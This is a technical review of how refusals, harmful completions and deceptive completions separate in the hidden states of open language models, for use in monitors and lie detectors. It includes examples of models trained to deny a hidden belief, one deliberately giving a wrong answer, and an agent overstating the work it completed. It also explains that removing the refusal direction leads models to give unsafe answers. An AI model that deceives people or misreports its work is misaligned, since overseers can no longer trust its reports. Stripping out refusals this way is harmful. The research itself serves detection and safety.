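# Latent-space separation of refusals from unsafe and deceptive completions in open language models

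## Hidden states, refusals and the completions being compared

When a chat model declines a request, its internal activations tend to fall in a recognisable region of a high-dimensional space called the latent space. Researchers can use distance in that space to compare a refusal with other completions the model might have written, such as an answer that supplies the unsafe help or one that asserts something the model represents as false. If these groups lie well apart, a monitor could in principle use the activations to distinguish them before anyone acts on the text. Researchers mostly make these measurements on open language models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

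### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the process as a running sum. At each layer an attention component brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a small neural network called an MLP then works on the result. Both add their output to the vector:

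vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last prompt token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt.

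The amount of data is modest. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. One vector on entry and one after each layer makes 29 vectors, or about 59,000 numbers per question, and an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory was enough to collect them. These numbers are not part of the model's answer. A company that sells access to a closed model returns text, perhaps with a few probabilities, and keeps the hidden states on its servers, so the company can study them but outsiders can't without the weights.

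### How a model comes to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and the model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly during later fine-tuning. Supervised refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals and raises the probability of the refusing words. Preference optimisation pushes the model towards whichever of two responses a rater prefers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both, along with newer methods in which the model reasons about safety before it answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes this newer kind of training for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model first learned to recall and reason over written safety policies, and then a judge model scored its behaviour during reinforcement learning.

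DeepSeek trained its large R1 model with a safety reward model built from 106,000 prompts marked safe or unsafe. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, by training them to imitate its outputs, have no documented safety training of their own, but they still refuse some requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that they inherited this behavior from R1. A study that compares two models of similar size may therefore be comparing "refusal regions" that arose in quite different ways.

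Fine-tuning also trains the model on a chat template, which places fixed special markers around the user's text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a model that refuses also represents the request as harmful. This work was partly motivated by the observation that refusal depends on the few markers between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer.

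A model can also decline because it does not know the answer. In Kazei's set of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 times, always on harmless questions about events after its training data ended. These refusals share some wording with safety refusals ("As an AI..."), but how far measurements of one kind apply to the other is an open question.

### The groups

A refused prompt is a request that the model declines to answer. Arditi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Llama-3 8B for an article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model replies that it cannot create content that defames anyone. A harmful completion is a response that provides the unsafe help a harmful request asks for, which in this example would be the article itself.

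A deceptive completion asserts something the model represents as false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. An honest answer asserts what the model represents as true. The same model answers honestly when it says it doesn't know the user's hair colour, because it has no hidden belief about it.

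Confabulation is a confident wrong answer that the model does not recognise as wrong. For example, when Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the correct answer. Zhou, Medina and Chawla apply the word to fluent but incorrect content in general, which would include lies. The narrower meaning is more useful for a comparison with deception because it distinguishes confabulations from lies, even though the two may look identical. Hidden states also provide some evidence for treating them separately. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that the hidden states of one type of hallucination largely overlap with those of factual answers, while another type forms its own clusters. Pooling confabulations with lies would therefore blur whatever separates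 lies from honest answers.

Some completions are hard to classify as either refusals or deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a test in which a model is given a multiple-choice biology question, told that a correct answer will help someone build a weapon, and required to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. This could be a deceptive completion or a refusal forced into the one-letter format. Smith and colleagues lean towards refusal, since a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit it.

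### Where to read the hidden state

Kazei reads the hidden states at the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but written nothing, partly to keep the model's own words out of the measurement. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, averages the hidden states of the first eight response tokens, and Chua and colleagues average the first 32. A response average captures what the model is doing as it answers, but it also picks up the wording. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, so some of the distance between a refusal and a compliant answer may come from opening words such as "I cannot" and "Sure".

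Even within the prompt, reading the hidden state a few tokens earlier or later changes the result. Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that the model had accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for these requests lay near those for refused harmful requests. At the last token of the template, just before the answer, they lay near those for accepted harmless requests. Hidden states therefore group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model is about to refuse or accept at the second. A study that reports "distance from refusals" needs to name the token it used.

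Deception detectors tend to read hidden states during or after the response, because the model has not asserted anything that could be false until it responds. One detector that Cooney and colleagues tested averages over the answer's tokens and leaves out the reasoning. Another reads the hidden state at the model's yes or no when it is asked afterwards whether it lied.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the answer, pose a further problem. In ordinary chat models, the choice between refusing and complying has to occur at the boundary between prompt and response, but Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that in four reasoning models the chain of thought also affects the outcome. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), such models favour openers like "Okay" and "Alright" in their last layers whether or not they later refuse. An average over the first eight tokens of a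 reasoning trace would therefore mostly capture these openers.

What goes wrong if a researcher compares a prompt state with a response state? Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, offer a decomposition that makes the problem visible. At a given layer they split every hidden state into four parts:

hidden state = overall mean + position part + context part + remainder

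The position part of a hidden state is what tokens at the same place in a sequence share, whatever the text, and the context part is what all the tokens of one text share, wherever they are. When a hidden state at the end of a prompt is subtracted from one in the answer to that prompt, the overall mean and the context part cancel, leaving the difference between the position parts and between the remainders. A researcher who compared hidden states from the end of refused prompts with hidden states from within harmful completions could therefore find a gap even if the model treated the two groups alike.

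In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Song and Zhong measured the size of the position part as 0.84 relative to the states with their mean removed, on ordinary web text. In Llama 2 it was between 0.07 and 0.21, depending on the text. These lower figures suggest that position is less of a concern in newer models, but they do not cover the contrast between the last prompt token in a chat model, which is always the same template marker, and response tokens, which are ordinary words. Xu tried pipelines that mixed prompt and response states but abandoned them because the effects of prompt format could be mistaken for the geometry of the response.

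Reading both groups at the same position fixes this, because most of the shared part then cancels. A refusal direction is usually the difference between two centroids read at one position, so the shared part already mostly cancels. That probably helps explain why Chua and colleagues found that refusal directions from the prompt and from the response were still roughly aligned in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

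### Who assigns the labels

Every distance between groups depends on how the examples were labeled. The simplest method is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses only the first token, "I" for Llama-3.1-8B and "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B. In a check against full responses, those tokens began the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. But phrase matching doesn't show whether the rest of the response is harmful, or even coherent. It can also mislabel an ordinary answer as a refusal. In one of their tests, Zhao and colleagues counted the answer "No" as a refusal token. When a reader objected that "No" was simply an answer to the question, they agreed that what they had measured might be shallower than a true refusal.

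Safety classifiers assess content instead. Arditi and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful text, alongside their phrase list. Xu combined the two kinds of evidence into one rule. Both groups had to come from harmful prompts. A harmful completion had to be flagged by Llama Guard and contain no refusal, while a refusal had to contain one and not be flagged. Of 800 harmful prompts, 752 produced refusals by this rule and 47 produced harmful completions. Xu discarded conflicting cases, which keeps the groups clean but removes the ambiguous completions, where one would expect the groups to lie closest together.

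For subtler distinctions, researchers use a language model as the judge. Kazei replaced phrase matching with a three-way judgement (correct, refusal or wrong), because a grader that only checks for the right answer can't distinguish refusals from confabulations. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, but its agreement with a much stronger model with web search was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

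Judges of deception need longer instructions. *AgentDecept* (2026) has its judge extract the facts before deciding whether there was deception. An AI agent that imports eight of ten files and reports importing all ten is being deceptive, but one that reports the two failures is not. Misunderstandings and open refusals don't count as deception either. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise excludes ordinary error, transparent fiction, and openly harmful behaviour that doesn't mislead.

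These labels are most reliable when the transcript alone shows whether they are correct. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of about 163,000 transcripts, and in half of them the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. They estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a different dataset, which marked a model as lying when it answered a question correctly under neutral wording and incorrectly under a harmful framing. With this method, an error in the answer key can cause an honest reply to be labelled a lie. Their checking model disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. The checking model also makes mistakes, but the difference between 34% and 0.74% is large.

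### Why deception requires a belief

Labelling a completion deceptive requires evidence about what the model believes, because a model can state a falsehood that it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether it states them), and reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour.

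Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. Its answer is false, and its pretraining data surely contained the correct answer many times. But the fine-tuning may have changed what the model represents about the sky, in which case the answer is sincere. Or it may only have attached the word "green" to a certain form of question, which Smith and colleagues call conditioned behaviour and compare to an opossum playing dead. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue while it writes "green".

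Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence for a belief, and the green sky is a hard case for all three.

- The context may contain clear evidence for the statement. A bare question about the sky's colour contains none. One could add a weather report describing a clear blue sky, and "green" would then count as a knowing falsehood, but a mere reflex would earn the same label.
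- The model may state the belief once some pressure disappears from the prompt. Here the pressure is in the weights, so there is nothing in the prompt to remove.
- The model may fit a body of training text that it could not fit without taking the statement as true. Pretraining text supports blue. The fine-tuning text came later and may support green.

A better test is to ask the model questions that depend on the sky's colour without mentioning it, such as which paint would match a cloudless sky at noon. Cooney and colleagues did this for their models with a hidden belief about gender, using translations and similar tasks outside the training data. One base model acted on the belief in 60% of cases and a newer one in 78%, which is good evidence of a belief, though not a consistent one. If the model that says the sky is green also consistently chose green paint, that would suggest it is sincere.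 Choosing blue would show that it still has the knowledge somewhere, but not that the knowledge is active when it says "green". Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies.

A chain of thought that mentions a blue sky just before the answer "green" would come closer, provided the written reasoning reflects what the model computes. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity here, since proving that a model believes otherwise is already a form of lie detection, and the verified examples are therefore those that some method could catch. *Rift* (2026) adds a control to the comparison between an honest model and a knowing liar. The control is a "naive liar", fine-tuned to give the same wrong answers without ever having learned the right ones. If the two liars' hidden states differ, the difference cannot be explained by wrong answers alone.

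A researcher with defensible labels may read both groups at the same position and find very little distance between refusals and deceptive completions. The model may have lost the distinction, or the measurement may have missed it because it lies in another layer, at another token, or along a direction that the chosen distance hardly registers. The researcher can't tell which from the small distance alone.

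## The refusal direction and the refusal centroid

Researchers measure how far a hidden state is from refusals using a fixed reference, either a direction or a centroid. The direction is used to measure the state's position along one line, while the centroid is used to measure its distance from the average refusal. Both references are computed from averages, but the same state can be close to refusals by one measure and far from them by the other.

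### Difference in means

To compute a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless requests and reads the hidden state at the same layer and token position each time. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

refusal direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Researchers call this method difference in means. The resulting vector points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. If the model refused every harmful request in the set, mean(harmful) is also the refusal centroid.

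The method needs few prompts. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) drew repeated samples of 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones, and compared each sample's direction with one computed from almost 20,000 prompts. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

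A more serious problem is that the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and Zhao and colleagues later found a separate harmfulness direction. To test this, Joad and colleagues took harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused and subtracted the average of harmless prompts it had answered. The resulting direction should nearly match the usual one if the usual one represents refusal itself, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. The direction from wrongly refused prompts was less stable (0.77 between repeated estimates, against 0.92 for the usual one), but the extra noise is far too small to explain a similarity of 0.1. When both groups were harmful and only the model's response differed, the similarity to the usual direction was 0.47. *Over-Refusal and Representation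 Subspaces* (2026) also reports that wrongful refusals have a separate direction and spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests. Much of what researchers call the refusal direction therefore seems to represent harm.

### Choosing the layer and the position

The formula gives a different vector for each layer and token position, and Arditi and colleagues computed one in every layer at each template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. They tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept only those that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and barely changed its next-token probabilities on harmless requests when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might merely encode the "I" of "I cannot". From the remaining candidates, they chose the one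 whose removal most reduced refusal.

The token position and layer of the chosen vectors varied considerably between models. The best position was the last template token in nine of the 13 models, but in both Llama-3 models it was the marker that closes the user's turn. The best layer was 26% of the way through Llama-2 70B and 78% of the way through Qwen 72B. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) skips the search and reads the direction at fixed fractions of the model's depth (36%, 62.5% and 75%). This prevents a researcher from picking the layer with the most flattering result, but a fraction that suits one model may be badly wrong for another.

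Arditi and colleagues scored refusal by the probability of opening tokens such as "I", which fails if a model refuses in unusual words. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) chose the refusal direction from hidden states alone. They first found the 10% of layers in which harmful and harmless prompts had the lowest cosine similarity. They then looked for the candidate direction that, in those layers, made harmless prompts most resemble harmful ones when added and harmful prompts most resemble harmless ones when removed. These directions steered models about as well as those chosen from text.

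Both methods select the layer where intervening with a vector changes behaviour most. Refusals may lie farthest from other completions at a different layer, so a researcher who measures distances only at the selected layer could miss a larger gap.

### One coordinate or a distance in every dimension

A direction turns a hidden state h into a single number, its projection:

projection = (h · r) / |r|

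Here r is the refusal direction, |r| is its length, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The distance to the refusal centroid c is the straight-line distance |h − c|, and every dimension contributes to it.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Put the harmless centroid at (0, 0) and the refusal centroid at (6, 0), so the refusal direction runs along the first axis. State A is at (3, 0) and state B is at (3, 4). Both have a projection of 3, halfway between the centroids, but A is 3 units from the refusal centroid and B is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away. The second coordinate might encode the topic of the request, or the difference between a refusal and a lie, and neither would affect the projection.

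Adding a second centroid does not necessarily help. B also lies 5 units from the harmless centroid, so assigning each state to the nearer centroid gives a tie for B, as it does for A. The squared distance to the harmless centroid minus the squared distance to the refusal centroid equals 2(h · r) plus a constant. Everything perpendicular to the refusal direction cancels, so the nearest-centroid rule is equivalent to applying a cutoff to the projection onto that direction.

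Distance from the refusal centroid combines differences across every dimension, so it can almost hide a clear difference along the refusal direction. Each hidden state in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 numbers. Suppose, unrealistically, that these vary independently across refused prompts, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical refused prompt then lies about √4096 = 64 units from the centroid. If a second group has the same spread but is shifted 6 units along the refusal direction, the two groups' projections onto that direction hardly overlap. However, the second group's typical distance from the refusal centroid is about 64.3, an increase of less than half a standard deviation in that distance.

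Harmless prompts usually have a nonzero component along the refusal direction, so a projection of zero doesn't indicate an ordinary harmless request. Siu and colleagues therefore keep the harmless centroid alongside the direction as a reference point, following an earlier method called affine concept editing.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) subtracts the harmless centroid from each harmful prompt's hidden state to get one shift per prompt. The average shift is the refusal direction, and the variation around it gives the other dimensions of a "refusal subspace". Training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread the shifts over more dimensions, so that one coordinate captures less of refusal and removing the single direction has less effect.

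### Adding and removing the direction

Two well-separated centroids show only a correlation. A model could represent that a request is harmful without that information contributing to its refusal. Steering tests for a causal effect by shifting the hidden states along the refusal direction and checking whether the behaviour changes.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran such tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction made them refuse far less often and give more unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga with the direction added, it replied that such information could be dangerous. These results show that the direction influences refusal, though it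 may also represent other things.

The refusal direction seems to represent something besides refusal. Removing it barely changed most scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently (from 61.8 to 59.5 in Llama-3 70B, for example). Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to find directions that control refusal with fewer side effects, and these reduced the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy by 40% on average. This suggests that a direction computed as a plain difference in means includes some content that refusal doesn't need.

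Arditi and colleagues presented their work mainly as proof that a direction controlling refusal exists. Other directions might control it too, and ordinary refusals might not all lie along the one they found.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions, where a cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with no negative weights. They also found that two perpendicular directions need not be independent, because intervening on one can alter the other's effect. A state can move along one basis vector of a cone without changing its projection on another, so measuring a single projection can miss the movement. However, the researchers found these directions by optimisation, and a direction that produces refusal when added is not necessarily one that the model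 uses when it refuses unaided.

Joad and colleagues started from ordinary prompts instead. They computed directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had a similarity of about 0.95 or more, so the choice of prompts does not explain the differences between categories. The directions for safety categories clustered together, separately from those for missing information or ability.

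Despite these angles, steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. On a test set of 200 prompts, adding any one of them raised Gemma's refusal rate from 50% to at least 92% on requests it should refuse, and to at least 93% on harmless requests. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Some of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since the directions' effects can't differ much once the model refuses nearly everything, but weaker steering gave a similar trade-off. The effects were less uniform in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals to only 65% in Llama and not at all in Qwen.

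The style of refusal did change. Steering Gemma along the direction for humanising requests produced refusals stating that it was not a person, while steering it along the direction for incomplete requests produced refusals stating that it didn't understand. In Llama, the style matched the direction less closely.

Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. Removing a direction computed from one category usually reversed fewer than a quarter of the model's refusals of harmful prompts, while removing one computed from a mixture of all eleven categories reversed 70% to 87%, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. All the categories shared a small core of features, and each also had some of its own. This may also help explain why a single direction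 worked so well for Arditi and colleagues, who had pooled harmful requests from several datasets.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

Prompts from different datasets differ in topic and style, which also affects directions computed as a difference in means. Some of the angle between Joad and colleagues' directions may therefore be due to topic and style rather than refusal.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. For example, a question about how to find someone's phone number calls for a knowledge-based refusal if the person is fictional, and for a safety-based refusal if the person is real and the number is private. Each question has a control, a minimally edited version that the model should answer. They tested Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma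 2 9B, each in its original form and after extra refusal training, and kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

Subtracting the controls from the refusals gave one direction for each kind. The cosine similarity between these directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, in layers between a quarter and halfway through. These values are well above the 0.4 to 0.6 typical of Joad and colleagues' categories, probably in part because of the matching. Son and colleagues also report the similarity at the layer where it was highest, which may account for some of the difference.

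They then split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a type-specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. This adds less than it seems to, because both lengths can be calculated from the cosine similarity. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a "shared" part of length 0.71.

Their transfer test is more informative. A linear probe trained to tell safety-based refusals from their controls also classified the knowledge-based ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge-based refusals reached only 58% to 63% on the safety-based ones, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety-based refusals rely more on the shared component. The invented names in the knowledge-based prompts may also contribute to this difference. A probe could do well on those prompts by detecting unfamiliar names, which would not help it classify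 requests about real people.

The two kinds of refusal diverged most sharply in the last layers, where the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry". The contrast between the two kinds separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the reason later. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control prompts, though the effect was strong in the retrained Llama and weak in the retrained Gemma.

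These results are relevant to Kazei's refusals, which all concerned events after the model's training data ended. Those refusals probably have much in common with safety refusals, but a boundary learned from them might identify safety refusals only slightly better than chance.

### Whether one centroid can represent every refusal

Suppose that each kind of refusal has its own centroid, that all of these lie at the same distance s from the harmless centroid, and that any two of their directions have the same cosine similarity c. Averaging k of them gives a pooled refusal centroid. The relevant distances are then:

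from each kind of refusal to the pooled centroid = s√((1 − 1/k)(1 − c))

from the harmless centroid to the pooled centroid = s√(1/k + (1 − 1/k)c)

For knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, with k = 2 and c about 0.75, the average refusal of each kind lies 0.35s from the pooled centroid and the average harmless request lies 0.94s from it, so one centroid represents both kinds fairly well. For eleven categories with c about 0.5, the distances are 0.67s and 0.74s, so the average refusal of any one kind is almost as far from the pooled centroid as the average harmless request is. A completion could therefore be a typical refusal of its kind and still lie far from the pooled centroid.

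In the same eleven-category example, every kind of refusal has an average projection of 0.74s onto the pooled direction, measured from the harmless centroid. This one coordinate can therefore identify refusals in general even where a single centroid can't, though it doesn't distinguish between kinds of refusal.

Real categories are less regular than this. Safety refusals cluster, so a centroid for them alone should work better than one for all eleven categories. Wrongly refused harmless requests, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, would fit either centroid badly. A researcher can keep a separate centroid for each kind of refusal and measure the distance to the nearest one, but this requires labels for why each request was refused.

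### Reasoning models

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought between the prompt and the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another by averaging over the whole chain of thought. They also changed the groups being compared, using only harmful or borderline prompts and subtracting the activations for those the model consistently answered from the activations for those it consistently refused. This should remove much of the effect of harmfulness from the difference. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, and the best layers for the chain-of-thought direction (19 to 23) were later than those for the prompt direction (15 to 17).

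Removing either direction made all four models refuse less, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models. Removing the chain-of-thought direction typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. On 24 requests that every model normally refused, removing the chain-of-thought direction had a much larger effect than removing the prompt direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while removing the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect in the other three models.

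Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) studied the same DeepSeek model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered it away from refusal with a direction taken from the end of the prompt and varied how they handled the chain of thought.

| Chain of thought | Steering | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
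| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently kept the model refusing, and reasoning written under steering had about half the full effect by itself. Refusal in this model depends on both the hidden states and the written reasoning. The prompt direction looks much stronger in Yang and colleagues' test than in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test of the same model. Yang and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, intervened differently and used another judge, so it is hard to know which of these differences explains the gap.

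Labels are also harder to get right. Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of 50 responses by hand and found that matching stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a Llama Guard classifier caught 84%.

A direction or centroid measured at the end of the prompt also cannot separate refusals from harmful completions when both follow the same prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model the same harmful request with different opening sentences for its chain of thought. After one opening it refused in all 15 continuations, and after another with nearly the same meaning it complied almost every time. The hidden state at the end of the prompt was the same in both cases because the prompt was identical.

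## Measuring distance and separation between groups of hidden states

After choosing a layer, a token position and a reference, a researcher still needs a formula to measure the distance or separation between two groups of hidden states. The same two groups can look nearly identical by one common formula and almost perfectly distinct by another, even when both are calculated correctly.

For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, or features. Refusals have their centroid at (0, 0) and harmful completions have theirs at (4, 2), so the mean difference is (4, 2). Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first feature might encode the topic of the request, which varies widely whether or not the model refuses. The second varies little within a group, so a shift of 2 is large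 for that feature.

### Distances

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two states a and b:

Euclidean distance = |a − b| = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

The two centroids are √(4² + 2²) = 4.47 apart, which is small compared with the spread among refusals. The first feature varies so much that two refusals picked at random are farther apart than the centroids about three-quarters of the time.

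Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two states and ignores their lengths:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine distance depends heavily on the location of the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are the same straight-line distance apart but have a cosine distance of only 0.005. All hidden states at a layer share a common part, which Song and Zhong call the overall mean. Unless a researcher subtracts it first, cosine distances can be tiny even between groups that differ clearly. The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance may matter little in practice. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that Euclidean distance worked best in its detector, but cosine distance also performed well.

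Both formulas can measure the distance from a state to a centroid, but a single centroid can represent a varied group badly, as with the eleven refusal categories. The k-nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by using the members of the group themselves:

k-nearest-neighbour distance from z to group C = average Euclidean distance from z to the k members of C closest to it

Xu used k = 5 and left each training state out of its own list of neighbours. The measure's weakness is that it depends on how many examples each group has. Xu's reference groups contained 526 refusals and 33 harmful completions, and five close neighbours are easier to find among 526 states than among 33, even if the two groups occupy regions of the same size.

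Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much the data vary in each direction:

Mahalanobis distance from h to centroid c = √((h − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. When the features are independent, as in the example, the formula amounts to dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation and then taking the Euclidean distance. The two centroids are √((4/10)² + (2/0.5)²) = 4.02 standard deviations apart. Almost all of this distance comes from the second feature, while most of the Euclidean distance came from the first.

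*TrajGuard* (2026) uses this distance to detect jailbreaks while a model is generating text. It first reduces the hidden states to their main directions of variation, then measures how far each new state lies from a benign group and a malicious group, using a separate covariance for each.

The rescaling can also hide a difference. If harmful completions differed from refusals only by a shift of 10 in the first feature, the Mahalanobis distance between the centroids would be just 1. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes this problem for detectors trained on only one group, which can miss a signal in a high-variance direction that a classifier trained on both groups would find.

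### Making distances comparable across layers and models

Raw distances are in arbitrary units that differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance of a feature within a group was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Standard deviations were therefore more than 600 times larger in Gemma, and two equally well-separated centroids would be farther apart by the same factor. Within one model, hidden states also tend to get longer from layer to layer.

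Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, correct for this by dividing the refusal direction at each layer by the average length of the hidden states there:

normalised refusal direction = (mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)) / average of |h| over all prompts

They used the length of the normalised vector to compare three models, each of which they had fine-tuned in three ways. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this length peaked in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary supervised training or preference optimisation, but rose only gradually after training on written safety reasoning. Without normalisation, growth in the size of the hidden states could have produced a rising curve in every case.

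Dividing by average length corrects for differences in scale but doesn't account for the spread within each group. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state would shrink the normalised distance without changing how much the groups overlap. A normalised distance of 0.3 in one model and 0.1 in another therefore doesn't show that the first model separates the groups better.

### Separation relative to spread

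Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / within-group standard deviation

It applies to one number per state, such as a single feature or a projection. In the example d is 0.4 for the first feature and 4 for the second. For a projection onto any direction w, with mean difference δ and within-group covariance Σ, the formula becomes:

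d along w = (w · δ) / √(wᵀ Σ w)

Xu's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) summarises every dimension at once:

SNR = |mean of A − mean of B|² / (scatter of A + scatter of B)

If a group's scatter is the average squared distance of its members from their centroid, each group in the example has a scatter of 10² + 0.5² = 100.25. The SNR is 20 / 200.5, or about 0.10, because the variance of the first feature dominates the denominator. This looks like almost no separation, even though the second feature alone separates the groups by four standard deviations.

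A low SNR means that two groups separate poorly along a typical direction, but the best direction can separate them far better. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows this by calculating the average d² along a random direction. It is roughly the squared centroid distance divided by the total variance within a group, which is twice Xu's SNR. Xu's SNR for refusals and harmful completions peaked at 0.275, which corresponds to a d of about 0.74 along a random direction. Xu's detector, which uses nearest-neighbour distances at the same layer, ranked the two groups as well as a single projection with a d of about 2.5 would.

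Noël tested the formula on prompts that resemble evaluations and prompts that resemble ordinary use. The formula gave the right order of magnitude for random directions, but the ratio varied about eightfold between models while the actual separation between the two groups of prompts along those directions barely changed, so ranking models by this kind of ratio could be misleading.

The silhouette score uses distances between individual states. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

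silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b), averaged over all states

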